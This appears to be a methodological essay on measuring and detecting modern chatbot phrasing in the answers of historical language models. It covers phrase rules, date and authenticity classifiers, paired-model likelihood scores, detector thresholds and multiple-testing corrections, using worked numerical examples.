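A hand-written rule gives the same result every time, and anyone can see why it flagged an answer. Its main weakness is that it can miss paraphrases. Roongta and colleagues' opening rule treats "Thanks for sending this over" and "Thank you for sending this" as different. Adding more phrases catches more cases but also flags more polite phrases that were normal in the historical period.

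A language model can recognise an offer of help even when the wording is not on a list of stock phrases. But it may also mistake an old-fashioned courtesy for a chatbot's closing line, or overlook an assistant's habit because it has the same habit itself. It can even mislabel simple formatting. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) used Google's Gemma 3 to check whether translations kept the markdown of the originals. The paper reports that some labels were wrong but that the total was reliable enough for its purposes. False flags and misses can cancel out and leave a total nearly right, but the individual labels are then a poor guide to which answers to read or remove.

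Layout is therefore best left to rules, while praise, closing offers and two-sided answers need a reader or a language model. A judging model needs a narrow question and written conditions for each label. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) does this in its instructions for judging whether a model has taken on a nineteenth-century persona. The judge must choose exactly one of four labels, and one condition is that the model, when asked the date, gives a nineteenth-century date as its own present. Avoiding the question does not count. Instructions for labelling closing offers should be equally specific and include genuine letter endings as examples of what not to flag.

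Broad questions such as "Does this sound like a chatbot?" are likely to produce inconsistent labels. Roongta and colleagues cite a study by Chantal Shaib and colleagues in which annotators judged whether texts were "slop", a common term for bad AI writing. Agreement between pairs of annotators ranged from −0.15 to 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

### Checking the labels by hand

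To check the labels produced by a rule or a language model, two people should label the same sample of answers without seeing those labels or each other's. Their agreement shows how clear the definition is. If they often disagree about what counts as a closing summary, the definition needs work before anyone attributes errors to the rule or model.

The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

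κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose the people settle on 20 closing offers in 200 answers. The labeller flags 22 answers, including 16 of those 20. It agrees with the people on 190 answers, or 95%. Chance agreement would be 81%, so kappa is 0.73. A labeller that never flagged anything would still agree on 90% of the answers, but its kappa would be zero.

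Kappa combines two kinds of error that the analyst should also report separately. In this example the labeller misses four of the 20 real offers and wrongly flags six answers. The analyst should run the labeller on genuine recipes, catechism answers and letters too, to measure how often it mistakes period forms for chatbot habits, because that rate matters later for setting a threshold.

Rare features need a larger sample of answers. Suppose a labeller flags disclaimers in 50 of 2,000 answers. Someone can read all 50 to find the false flags, but estimating how many disclaimers the labeller missed means reading a sample of the other 1,950. If a random 300 of those contain one missed disclaimer, the best estimate is six or seven misses among the 1,950. Because that estimate rests on a single case, the true number could be anywhere from one to about 36.

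## What do classifiers and language-model likelihoods catch that word counts miss?

Classifiers and language-model likelihoods can catch an answer whose overall wording does not fit the period, even if no single phrase stands out. Phrase counts and layout rules need a feature that an analyst can list or that recurs often enough to count. A classifier, which is a program that learns from labelled examples, can combine many weak signs in one passage. A likelihood is the probability that a language model gives to a text, based on how predictable each word is from the words before it.

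In a 2025 experiment, Underwood and colleagues asked two models to continue the same passage on photography from a 1913 book. GPT-4o wrote that cold light "has revolutionized the approach to capturing images under varying light conditions". GPT-1914, a small model trained only on period books, wrote "We shall here only mention that it can be applied with advantage". The first reads like a modern press release and the second like a manual of the time, even though neither uses a word that was new in 1913. A 3-gram lookup would probably not separate them either, since it would find a few unseen 3-grams in both, as in almost any new sentence.

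Researchers have trained classifiers to predict when such passages were written and whether a person or a language model wrote them. Both tasks differ from detecting whether an answer shows the chatbot register.

### When did someone write it?

The date judge in the 2025 experiment was RoBERTa, a language model that reads a whole passage at once and can learn to label it. Underwood and colleagues trained it on part of the Corpus of Historical American English, which covers 1810 to 2009. The distance they reported between its estimates for imitations and for genuine passages was the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two spreads of dates and M is their average, then

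JSD = ½ Σ P log(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q / M),

where the sums run over all the dates. The result is 0 if the spreads are identical and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 if they don't overlap at all. If the judge dated 80% of the genuine passages before 1950 and 80% of the imitations after it, the divergence between those two splits would be 0.28. GPT-4o's 0.310 is slightly more than that, while GPT-1914 and the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini were both close to zero.

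The judge could not show whether those last two models were as good as they looked. Underwood and colleagues warn that the judge "probably uses coarse stylistic evidence". GPT-1914 has only 774 million parameters and its continuations make less sense than GPT-4o's, but this hardly affects the judge because it was trained only to estimate dates.

Human readers were harder to fool. In a second test, experts saw four unlabelled answers to the same question, three from models and one from a period source, and had to pick the period source. They chose correctly 56% of the time. They picked the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini's answer 30% of the time, untuned GPT-4o's 10% and untuned GPT-4o-mini's 4%. The two tests are not directly comparable, because the team fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini separately for each. For the expert test, the team also chose topics on which opinion has changed since 1914, so some experts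 may have recognised the genuine answer by its content. One topic was beriberi, which writers of the time often blamed on a fungus.

In *Chronologic*, Underwood and colleagues built a more careful date judge for the years 1831 to 1930. They used DeBERTa, a later model of the same general type as RoBERTa, and trained it in these steps:

1. They collected 4,325 texts by human writers from 1700 to 2020, with more volumes per decade in the century of interest than outside it.
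2. They drew 66,000 passages from these texts, 2,000 for each decade, and matched their lengths to those of real answers to the benchmark.
3. They divided the passages so that no author appeared in both the training set and the test set.
4. They trained the model to spread its estimate over 36 ten-year bins, from 1680 to 2040.

Taking the same number of passages from every decade stops the judge from scoring well by always guessing the decade with the most books. The passages also need to span a wide range of dates because an imitation can sound too old, and a judge trained only on text from the nineteenth century onward could not correctly date a passage that sounded like 1750.

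The judge was trained with soft targets. For a passage from 1883, the target was a bell curve centred on 1883 with a standard deviation of 15 years, rather than the 1880s bin alone. Training therefore penalised an estimate in the 1890s much less than one in the 1950s. This suits the way language changes, which is gradual and doesn't follow decade boundaries.

On genuine passages that it had not seen, the judge's average error was 16.7 years. Because each estimate is a spread of probabilities, the team calculated the error with the continuous ranked probability score. Let F(t) be the probability that the judge gives to year t or earlier, and let y be the true year. The score is

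CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − H(t))² dt,

where H(t) is 0 before year y and 1 from then on. If the judge put all its probability on one year, the score would be the number of years by which it missed. A bell curve centred on the right year, with the 15-year spread of the training targets, would still score about 3.5 years.

With an error of this size, the judge can't distinguish 1905 from 1915 in a single answer, but it can catch most twenty-first-century prose. GPT-4o's answers were dated an average of 79.1 years later than the dates they were meant to match. Answers from Talkie's conversational version were 12.6 years late. Its base model, which had no conversational training, was 30.2 years late, so lateness alone is not a sign of the chatbot register. Underwood and colleagues think Talkie sounds too modern for the nineteenth century because its training text probably contains more writing from later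 decades.

Another limit of the date judge is that its training texts were all written by people and end in 2020, before ChatGPT. It may date "Let me know if you would like more detail!" to the 2010s because the wording is modern, but it cannot distinguish a chatbot's closing line from one in an office worker's email. It could also miss a chatbot habit expressed in old-fashioned words. If a model began every reply with "A most admirable question, sir", it would be praising the question as assistants do, but the judge might well date the line to 1880.

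### Authors and short passages

Training and testing on different authors matters because a classifier can learn to recognise writers instead of periods. If Dickens appears in both the training and test sets, the classifier can date a passage to the 1850s by recognising his style, which would not help it date an unfamiliar writer. Alhathloul and Ahmad (2026) measured this effect in *Automatic Classification of Arabic Literature into Historical Eras*. Their best classifier assigned passages of up to 100 words to one of five eras with 65.8% accuracy when the same authors could appear in both sets, and 43.6% when they could not. Guessing would score 20%, so allowing authors to overlap nearly doubled the classifier's apparent advantage over chance.

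Passage length also affects whether a complex classifier is worth using. *Temporal Text Classification with Large Language Models* (Raihan and Zampieri, 2026) compared general-purpose language models with a support vector machine, a simple classifier given only weighted word counts. One test used British texts from 1710 to 1920, divided into three 70-year periods. The scores below combine the share of each period's passages that a method finds with the share of its labels that are right, and a perfect score is 1.

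| Passage length | Word-count classifier | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, five examples | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| 50 tokens | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| 100 tokens | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Word counts did better than either language model on 10-token passages. The language models did better only on longer passages, and usually only after seeing examples. Raihan and Zampieri also fine-tuned four smaller open models for the task, but none beat the word-count classifier on 100-token passages from this collection.

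Even the advantage on longer passages may come partly from memory. The collection draws on public sources such as Project Gutenberg, which the models have probably read, a risk the paper acknowledges. The sample passage in its instructions is the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*, which a model can date by knowing who wrote it, without knowing how English changed. Answers from a historical model are new text, so this kind of memory wouldn't help date them.

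These results suggest using classifiers on whole answers, and phrase searches and rules on single lines. A stock closing of nine words contains very little evidence for a date judge to use. If the analyst scores the whole answer instead, 140 words of good period advice may outweigh the closing line.

### Did a person or a model write it?

For the second judge in *Chronologic*, Underwood and colleagues trained another DeBERTa model to separate genuine period passages from machine-written ones. They used 29,000 genuine passages, together with imitations by base models, instruction-tuned models and reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. They matched the two groups in length so that the judge could not rely on it.

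The judge classified 88.1% of test passages correctly. Given a random genuine passage and a random imitation, it scored the genuine one higher about 94% of the time. Its accuracy was slightly higher, at 90.1%, on text from models that were not in its training data, including whole model families. Detectors of this kind often fail on such models, just as a date judge can fail on unfamiliar authors.

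The judge's success on new model families is another reason to doubt that it detects the chatbot register, because it must be using features that many models share. Some of its training imitations came from base models, which have not learned to offer help, so these features are probably more general, such as vague description or very predictable word choice. That would explain why Talkie's base and conversational versions received almost the same score.

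A high score can be misleading too. Underwood and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 340 questions with answers from period books. Its authenticity score rose from 11.9 to 88.4 out of 100, but its accuracy on fill-in-the-gap questions fell from 65.6% to 38.9%. Fine-tuning brought the prose much closer to the period without making the model better at working out what a passage needed to say.

To detect the chatbot register, a classifier would need training examples that differ in register and in little else. One way to provide them is to use three versions of each reply:

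- a genuine period reply, such as a newspaper's answer to a reader's question
- a machine-written version in plain period prose
- a machine-written version in assistant style, with the same facts

The classifier would have to label only the third version as chatbot register. Including the second version would keep the classifier from succeeding by recognising machine prose in general. An analyst should also leave one assistant out of the training examples and test the classifier on that assistant's replies, to check that it has not just learned the phrases one product uses most.

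### Measuring surprise in bits per byte

A likelihood test needs no labelled examples, because it uses a language model's own predictions. The usual measure is bits per byte, as in the tests with historical events. It adds up the model's surprise at each token:

bits per byte = −Σ log₂ p(token | everything before it) / length of the text in bytes.

In plain English text, each letter, space or punctuation mark takes one byte, so "Let me know if you would like more detail!" is 42 bytes long. If a model gives the sentence a probability of 1 in 2²¹, or about 1 in 2 million, the sentence's surprise is 21 bits, or 0.5 bits per byte. A lower figure means the text is easier for the model to predict.

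Dividing log-likelihood by the number of bytes makes it comparable between models that tokenize text differently. A model whose tokenizer splits "connexion" into three pieces makes three fairly easy predictions, while another model may predict the word in one step. Averaging over tokens would unfairly favour the first model.

How well a single model predicts a text does not show whether the text fits the period. In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) tested several models on Victorian prose that TimeCapsuleLLM had not seen in training. GPT-2, a modern model from 2019, had a perplexity (2 raised to the average number of bits per token) of 68.83. TimeCapsuleLLM predicted the prose much better, with a perplexity of 37.59. But Mistral-7B, a larger modern model, scored 16.50, or about 4.0 bits per token compared with 5.2 for TimeCapsuleLLM.

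Mistral's advantage remains after adjusting for tokenization. TimeCapsuleLLM's tokenizer splits Victorian text into about a tenth fewer tokens than modern tokenizers do, and adjusting for this raises Mistral's figure only to about 4.5. Mistral is the stronger model. It was trained on some Victorian prose along with everything else, and it is better at predicting almost any kind of English.

### A score from two matched models

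The obvious remedy is to compare two models that differ only in the age of their training text. Talkie and its modern twin are such a pair. According to talkie-lm's *talkie-web-13b-base*, the twin learned from 260 billion tokens of FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and Levine and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train both. For any text, an analyst could calculate

score = bits per byte under the modern twin − bits per byte under Talkie.

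The score is positive when Talkie predicts the text better and negative when the twin does. The subtraction largely removes the effect of anything that makes a text hard for both models to predict, such as an unusual surname or a long list of figures. This score is a proposal, and nobody seems to have published a test of it on a historical model's answers.

The calculation also works on parts of an answer. The table shows the results for lines from the assistant-style answer about the damp cellar. The figures are invented totals in bits, not divided by length.

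| Line | Modern twin | Talkie | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lime-wash the walls every spring." | 48 | 40 | +8 |
| "Place a box of quicklime in the dampest corner" | 80 | 62 | +18 |
| "Let me know if you would like more detail!" | 21 | 51 | −30 |

The twin assigns the closing line a probability about a billion times (2³⁰) higher than Talkie does, but the average hides this. Talkie was trained on far more text about lime-washing, and its advantage there brings the sum of the three differences to only −4, so the average would suggest that both models predict the answer about equally well. An analyst should therefore report the lowest-scoring sentence in each answer along with the average.

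A score of a billion to one should be compared with the scores that genuine period replies receive, not read as the odds that a modern person wrote the line. Each model only roughly approximates the prose of its period, and small errors in its probabilities multiply over many tokens.

*A Model of the Language Process* (Duderstadt and Helm, 2026) describes the published method closest to this score. Duderstadt and Helm trained one model to predict both missing words and publication years, using American texts from 1990 to 2019. When they tested it on "President [blank] made a speech today", its raw probabilities favoured Obama whichever year they specified. The name was so common in the training text, or so probable in the older model they had started from, that it outweighed the effect of the year.

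They corrected for this with Bayes' rule. If F is the word in the gap, C the rest of the sentence and T the year, then

P(F | C, T) = P(F | C) × P(T | F, C) / P(T | C).

The first term on the right is how likely the word is regardless of the year, and it caused the problem. Duderstadt and Helm replaced it with equal probabilities for the four most likely names. The corrected results followed the presidents' terms of office. The two-model score makes a similar correction by comparing the two models' predictions for the same words, so words common in both periods have little effect.

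The term P(T | C) in their formula removes the influence of the surrounding words on the estimated date. Context can also affect tests of a historical model, because a question in modern English could make a modern reply look more natural. When Luo and colleagues measured the surprise of historical events, they placed an introductory question before each description but counted only the bits in the description and its year. An analyst can likewise count only the bits in the answer, and should also write the questions in period English.

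### Evidence from benchmark questions

Two experiments support the idea that likelihoods respond to period style, although neither tested chatbot phrasing. In the more direct one, from *Chronologic*, Underwood and colleagues gave models the genuine period answer to each question along with three to seven wrong ones, and counted how often the genuine answer had the highest probability. Some wrong answers had factual errors and others had the wrong style.

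On questions that ask for a missing phrase or sentence, the Talkie base model chose correctly 39.5% of the time and its modern twin 18.2%. Guessing would score roughly 13% to 25%, depending on the number of wrong answers. The two models have the same design and were trained with the same amount of computation, so the difference comes from their training text. The gap was smaller on questions about knowledge and inference, where Talkie scored 44.0% and the twin 34.1%. Many of those answers are only a few words long, so style can influence their probability less.

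Modern models could do worse than guessing when the answer was a phrase or sentence. Qwen 2.5 7B picked the genuine answer only 8.6% of the time. Underwood and colleagues suggest that such models assigned higher probability to modern-sounding wrong answers than to authentic ones. Further training on 119 books from 1875 to 1924, with a small amount of instruction data, raised the figure to 36.2%.

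The second experiment, by Luo and colleagues, used HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most sensible ending for a description of an everyday activity. The team kept the 5,362 of its 10,042 questions on subjects that have changed little over the centuries, such as cooking and fishing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then rewrote some of these with old-fashioned prose and settings, so that baking cookies might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". The result was 2,048 questions meant to be as difficult as the originals.

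| Model | Modern wording, % correct | Old-fashioned wording, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48.2 | 41.2 |
| Talkie, base | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| TypewriterLM, base | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| GPT-1900, base | 32.3 | 36.0 |

The two modern models lost 12 and 7 points, while TypewriterLM and GPT-1900 each gained about 4. If the rewriting had simply made the questions harder or easier, all the models' scores should have moved in the same direction. Talkie's small gain was not statistically significant. Its training text runs to 1930, so perhaps modern wording hindered it less.

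The rewriting changed the setting as well as the style, and a model trained on a lot of text about hearths may do better for that reason alone. Claude's old-fashioned prose is also an imitation, so the result does not show how the models would respond to real period text. *Chronologic* is stronger evidence on that point because its correct answers came from real books.

### Weaknesses of the two-model score

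Using Talkie to score its own answers would be circular. The conversational version was built from the base model, so the base model will assign a high likelihood to much of what it writes, whether or not it fits the period. Talkie and its twin are therefore better suited to scoring another model's answers, such as TypewriterLM's. Even then, the scores would not flag a phrase from the 1920s, which is too late for a model with a 1913 cutoff.

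A researcher could score Talkie itself by copying what Underwood and colleagues did with Qwen. The original Qwen model would be the modern model in the pair, and the version with extra training on period text would be the other. This takes much less compute than training a large model from scratch, and both models would share a tokenizer. But the second model would retain much of what Qwen learned from modern English, so it might assign too high a probability to modern phrases.

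A score that compares the likelihoods from two models should use base models for both, because conversational training makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. In the event test by Luo and colleagues, descriptions of events before the cutoff took 1.138 bits per byte for Talkie's base model and 1.320 for the conversational version. Fine-tuning TypewriterLM on the small instruction set raised its figure from 1.235 to 1.958. Comparing a base model with a conversational one would mix the effect of conversational training with the effect of period.

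Scanning errors can also distort the comparison. Talkie was trained on machine transcriptions of printed pages, which are full of broken words and stray marks, while its twin was trained on web pages. If genuine period passages contain such errors, Talkie will assign them a higher probability than its twin will, and they will look more period-like than clean text of the same age. A historical model's answers may contain few such errors and would score worse as a result. Scanning errors in the genuine passages should therefore be carefully corrected.

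Poor transcriptions also make Talkie somewhat weaker than its twin, even though the two models were trained with the same amount of computation. Levine and colleagues found that, for equal computation, training on ordinary machine transcriptions gave only 30% of the performance of training on human ones, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. This difference in ability could shift all the scores towards "modern", so zero is not a natural dividing line.

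The score depends on facts as well as wording. When Levine and colleagues gave Talkie nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times*, surprise rose for events after 1930, most of all for those in the 1950s and 1960s. An answer that mentioned television sets would score low even if it were written in perfect Edwardian prose. An analyst studying register should first set aside answers with factual leakage, or check which words lowered the score.

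The first comparison also doesn't separate the chatbot register from modern English in general, because the twin learned from ordinary web pages. Comparing the twin's base model with a version trained to converse as an assistant could help. Phrases that become much more probable after that training are likely to belong to the chatbot register. The conversational version would be worse at predicting ordinary prose, so the analyst would have to look for phrases whose change in probability stands out from the rest of the answer.

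Almost any language model, whatever its period, may assign higher probability to machine-written text than to human writing. On the harder questions in Underwood and colleagues' likelihood test, wrong answers written by language models scored higher than the genuine answer in 55% of the questions that included them, compared with 39% for wrong answers that people had written for the benchmark. This is possibly because language models tend to produce probable word sequences, which other language models also rate as probable. Subtracting one model's surprisal from another's should reduce this effect, but would remove it only if both models predicted machine prose equally well.

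### What each method can tell a reader

The methods differ greatly in what they can show a reader about why a program flagged a passage.

| Method | What it can show the reader | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase lookup | the phrase, with any examples in dated books | whether it suits its place in the answer |
| Frequency statistics | how often the model and period writers use a phrase | whether one particular use is wrong |
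| Layout and opening rules | the line that matched and the rule | paraphrases of the same habit |
| Date judge | a range of likely dates | which words led to it |
| Authenticity judge | a probability that a person wrote the passage | which words led to it, and whether they are chatbot habits |
| Two-model likelihood | a score for every word or sentence | why a low-scoring phrase is unusual |
| Reasoning model | an explanation in words | whether the explanation is the real reason |

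An analyst can partly explain a score from a classifier or language model by deleting one sentence at a time and scoring the answer again. If removing "I'd be happy to help!" moved the estimated date from 1985 to 1915, that sentence strongly affected the estimate. The method works less well when the score depends on several weak signs together, because removing any one of them may change little.

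In *Chronologic*, Underwood and colleagues tested whether reasoning models could choose the genuine answer over their own poor attempts at the same question. The models succeeded 71% to 84% of the time. Such models can also give reasons for their judgments. In the test with four descriptions of clothing, Claude Opus 5 noted that the machine-written one described a sleeve in three clauses without naming a fabric. It used terms such as "pelisse" and "gros de Naples" to date another to about 1825 to 1835, too early for a magazine of the 1870s.

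A list of overused phrases would not have caught the missing fabric, because word counts don't show what a writer of the period would have felt obliged to mention. Claude's verdicts in this example were all correct, but the team call such explanations "slightly theatrical and Holmesian". A model can reach the right verdict and then give a reason that played little part in reaching it.

Human explanations can be wrong in the same way. Grigorian and Yaghoobian asked two scholars of English to judge ten genuine Victorian excerpts and ten generated by TimeCapsuleLLM. In nine of their 20 judgments on the genuine excerpts, the scholars said the text was machine-made. One scholar judged a generated passage about parish life genuine because it was boring, and rejected an excerpt from Dickens because it contained "brick-and-mortar", which the scholar thought was coined in the 1990s. The phrase was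 in use in the nineteenth century, and a search of dated books would have corrected the mistake. The same search is sensible whenever a classifier, a likelihood score or a reasoning model flags a particular phrase.

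## How is a detector kept from flagging genuine period prose?

To keep a detector from flagging genuine period prose, an analyst runs it on real period passages that weren't used to build it, then sets the threshold so that the detector flags very few of them. The passages should match the model's answers in date, length and genre. A date judge placing an answer in 1907, or a search finding four suspicious phrases in it, doesn't mean much until the analyst knows how often real letters and manuals score as badly.

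A threshold set on one kind of text can flag most human writing of another kind. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested AI-text detectors on Kazakh, and one widely downloaded detector flagged 81.4% of the human-written passages. For some other detectors, the researchers set the threshold on human-written Kazakh, aiming for a 1% false positive rate, and the rate on new human passages stayed between 0.6% and 1.4%. Those detectors still missed much of the machine-written text, so a well-chosen threshold protects genuine prose but can't make a weak detector better at telling human from machine writing.

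### Setting the threshold

Suppose a detector gives higher scores to prose that sounds more like a chatbot. An analyst scores 1,000 genuine period passages and sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score, which makes the false positive rate on those passages 1%. To learn whether that rate holds for other period prose, the analyst needs a second set of genuine passages by different authors.

If the detector also flags 10 of 1,000 passages in the second set, the best estimate of its false positive rate is 1%. But ten is a small number, and chance could easily have made it six or fifteen. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for a share p measured on n passages:

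(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96. With p = 0.01 and n = 1,000, the interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. In 2,000 answers from a model with no chatbot phrasing at all, the analyst should therefore expect somewhere between 11 and 37 false alarms.

The formula assumes that the passages are independent, which they are not if many come from the same book. Suppose 50 books supply 20 passages each, and flags within a book have a correlation of 0.1. The sample is then equivalent to 1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.1), or about 345 independent passages, and the interval widens to between 0.4% and 2.7%. Resampling whole books avoids the need to guess the correlation. Underwood and colleagues similarly group passages by volume when they calculate intervals for their style scores in *Chronologic*.

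A stricter threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more of what the detector is meant to catch. In *SnapJudge* (2026), which covers mathematical writing, one detector caught 93.8% of proofs by leading models when its threshold allowed one false positive in 1,000, but 67.8% when it allowed one in 100,000. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that the false positive rate of GPTZero, a commercial detector, rose about tenfold under a looser rule that counted "mixed" verdicts as AI and also accepted less confident ones.

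Very low false-positive rates are hard to verify. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 genuine period passages with no flags.

### Matching length and genre

A detector is more likely to flag a long passage of genuine prose by mistake, because the passage has more chances to contain a suspicious phrase. Suppose a rule flags any passage with at least one phrase from a list, and every 50 words of genuine prose have a 1% chance of containing one. The rule will flag 3% of 150-word passages and nearly 10% of 500-word passages. A false-positive rate measured on 500-word extracts would then be about three times too high for a chatbot-length answer of 150 words.

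Genre can matter even more. Epoch AI ran three commercial detectors on 495 passages that people had written before 2022. Two flagged none. The third, Originality.ai, flagged 19, and 16 of those were among the 165 passages of fiction. Its false positive rate was 10% for fiction and about 1% for blogs and scientific writing, which gave an overall rate of 4%.

Letters are the genre most likely to be flagged wrongly, because they contain offers of help and polite closings. If 100 of the 1,000 genuine passages are letters and all ten flags fall on them, the false positive rate is 10% for letters and close to zero for everything else. An analyst who knew only the overall rate of 1% would greatly underestimate the false flags on answers to questions that ask for a letter. Evaluations should therefore report the false positive rate for each genre, and letters may need their own threshold.

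Reading the genuine passages that a detector flags often shows why it flagged them. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), a threshold meant to allow 1% false positives allowed more on real web pages. The false positives clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates had triggered them. Running heads and publishers' advertisements could also trigger false positives in scanned books.

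A modernised edition is a poor substitute for the original text. *Style as a Confound* (2026) found that some detectors gave academic papers lower AI scores after professional editing, while others gave them higher scores. An editor who updates the spelling and punctuation of an 1880 letter could likewise raise or lower its score.

Nobody used AI in 1910, so every flag on a correctly dated and transcribed passage from that year is a false alarm. This makes old prose useful for testing a detector. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, found that the detector Pangram flagged none of the research abstracts they tested from 2013 to 2015 but 14.9% of those from 2023 to 2025. They could not tell how many of the recent flags were mistakes, since some authors had probably used AI.

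### Chronologic's percentiles

A single threshold works badly for a date judge, because a passage from 1840 and a passage from 1925 tend to produce different errors. Underwood and colleagues dealt with this in *Chronologic* by comparing each answer only with genuine passages of similar date and length:

1. They assembled about 43,000 passages of genuine prose, mostly from 1831 to 1930 with a margin of ten years at each end, and divided them into six groups by length.
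2. For each answer, they selected the passages in the same length group that were published within ten years of the date the question specified.
3. They calculated how many years too late or too early the judge had dated the answer, and did the same for each selected passage.
4. They ranked the answer's error among the errors for the genuine passages, which gave it a percentile.

If the passages were spread evenly over the years and length groups, each answer would have about 1,250 genuine passages to compare with. Suppose an answer is meant for 1880 and the judge dates it to 1907, which is 27 years too late. If the judge dates 350 of the 1,250 genuine passages more than 27 years too late, the answer is at the 72nd percentile, which is not unusual.

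If a model's answers were indistinguishable from genuine prose, their percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Underwood and colleagues measure the departure from an even spread with the Wasserstein distance. Let F(u) be the share of answers with a percentile of u or lower. Then

W = ∫₀¹ |F(u) − u| du.

W is 0 for a perfectly even spread. It reaches its maximum of 0.5 if the judge's error for every answer is later than its errors for all the genuine passages compared with that answer, or if it is earlier for every answer.

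Even genuine prose would not give a distance of exactly 0, because a limited number of percentiles is never spread perfectly evenly. The team therefore simulated 2,000 faultless models, each a random set of genuine passages with the same mix of dates and lengths as the real model's answers. Their average distance, W₀, is the authentic baseline. It depends mainly on the number of answers, and is roughly 0.03 for 100 independent answers and 0.01 for 900.

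The final score is

f = 100 × (1 − max(0, W − W₀) / (0.5 − W₀)).

If W is 0.10 and W₀ is 0.03, the fraction is 0.07 / 0.47, or 0.149, and the score is about 85. The "max" caps the score at 100 when a model's spread happens to be more even than that of the simulated models.

By this measure, Talkie's conversational version scored 87.7, with a 95% interval of 82.4 to 92.4, and its base model scored 54.4. GPT-6-Astra scored a near-perfect 99.3, even though the judge dated its answers four years too late on average.

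A model can also lose points for being too typical. If every answer fell at the 50th percentile, W would be 0.25 and, with the same W₀, the score would be only 53. Real writers sometimes sound old-fashioned or ahead of their time, so a model that never did either would be distinguishable from them.

An analyst could use the same method with other scores, such as a count of assistant phrases or the difference between two models' likelihoods, but two changes would be worth making. *Chronologic* matches its windows by date and length but not genre, so the first change is to match genre too, which matters more for closing offers than for dates. The second is to report the share of answers above the 99th percentile, because W is an average over all the answers and a fault that affects only a few may barely change it. Suppose 5% of 900 answers scored as more chatbot-like than every genuine passage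 in their windows, while the rest were spread evenly. W would be 0.025 and the score would still be about 97, but about 6% of the answers would be above the 99th percentile instead of the expected 1%.

### Testing thousands of phrases at once

Phrase statistics also produce false alarms because the analyst tests so many phrases. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. At the usual cutoff of 0.05, testing 5,000 phrases that the model uses no more often than period writers did would still flag about 250 of them.

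The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance cutoff by the number of tests. Underwood and colleagues used it in 2025 when they compared how often readers chose each of four sources. It suits a handful of comparisons, but for 5,000 phrases the cutoff becomes 0.00001, and the test would miss many real habits.

The Benjamini-Hochberg correction allows some false alarms but limits their expected share among the flagged phrases. This share is the false discovery rate, and the analyst chooses its limit, q. For m phrases, the steps are:

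1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the phrase at rank k a limit of (k / m) × q.
3. Find the last phrase in the list whose p-value is within its limit.
4. Flag that phrase and all those before it.

The table applies these steps to ten invented p-values, with q set at 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | yes |
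| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | yes |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.020 | yes |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | no |
| 7 | 0.048 | 0.035 | no |
| 8 | 0.21 | 0.040 | no |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.045 | no |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.050 | no |

The fourth phrase exceeds its limit, but the procedure flags it anyway because the fifth is within its limit. Without correction the analyst would have flagged seven phrases, and with the Bonferroni correction only two. If the same procedure flagged 200 phrases out of 5,000, on average at most about ten should be false alarms.

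That guarantee holds if the tests are independent or tend to rise and fall together. Overlapping phrases such as "happy to" and "happy to help" usually rise and fall together, though it is better to merge them so that one habit is counted once. Phrases that can replace each other, such as "must" and "need to", may move in opposite directions. The stricter Benjamini-Yekutieli correction works however the tests are related. It divides q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is about 9 for 5,000 phrases.

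Neither correction fixes an incorrect p-value. The invented phrase with a single hit in a model's answers and a z-score of 4.8 has a p-value of about 0.000002, so it would pass even the Bonferroni test. The analyst still has to require that a phrase appear in more than one answer.

A direct check is to run the whole procedure on genuine period prose. The analyst sets aside a random group of period authors and samples as many words from them as the model produced, then treats this sample as the model's output and compares it with the remaining authors' prose. Any phrase the procedure flags is a false alarm, or at most a quirk of those authors. If it flags 60 phrases, a list of 80 from the model deserves little trust.

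### Words copied from the question

A detector calibrated on genuine period prose can still raise false alarms because of prompt echo, in which a model repeats modern wording from the question. If someone asks a historical model "What are the key benefits of lime-washing?", it may begin "The key benefits of lime-washing are", repeating the questioner's modern phrase. The usual baseline does not account for this because the period writers were not answering that question.

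*Chronologic* shows how easily modern wording gets into questions about the past. One question, about a type of antenna, contains the phrase "primary advantage", which is close to "primary driver", a phrase Underwood and colleagues identify as modern. Another calls for a line of dialogue from an 1892 novel and includes the explanation that the character "requests her healing". His line in the novel is "Cover her and heal her, old woman", but one of the wrong answers supplied with the question contains "now I demand your healing". The abstract noun "healing" probably came from the question.

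No published study seems to measure how much prompt echo adds to the chatbot phrasing of historical models. A researcher could estimate it by asking every question twice, once in modern English and once in period English. If a detector flagged 36 of 200 answers to the modern versions and 22 of 200 to the period versions, the wording of the questions would account for about seven percentage points of the modern flag rate. If 20 questions led to a flag only in the modern version and six only in the period version, chance would produce a split at least that uneven less than 1% of the time.

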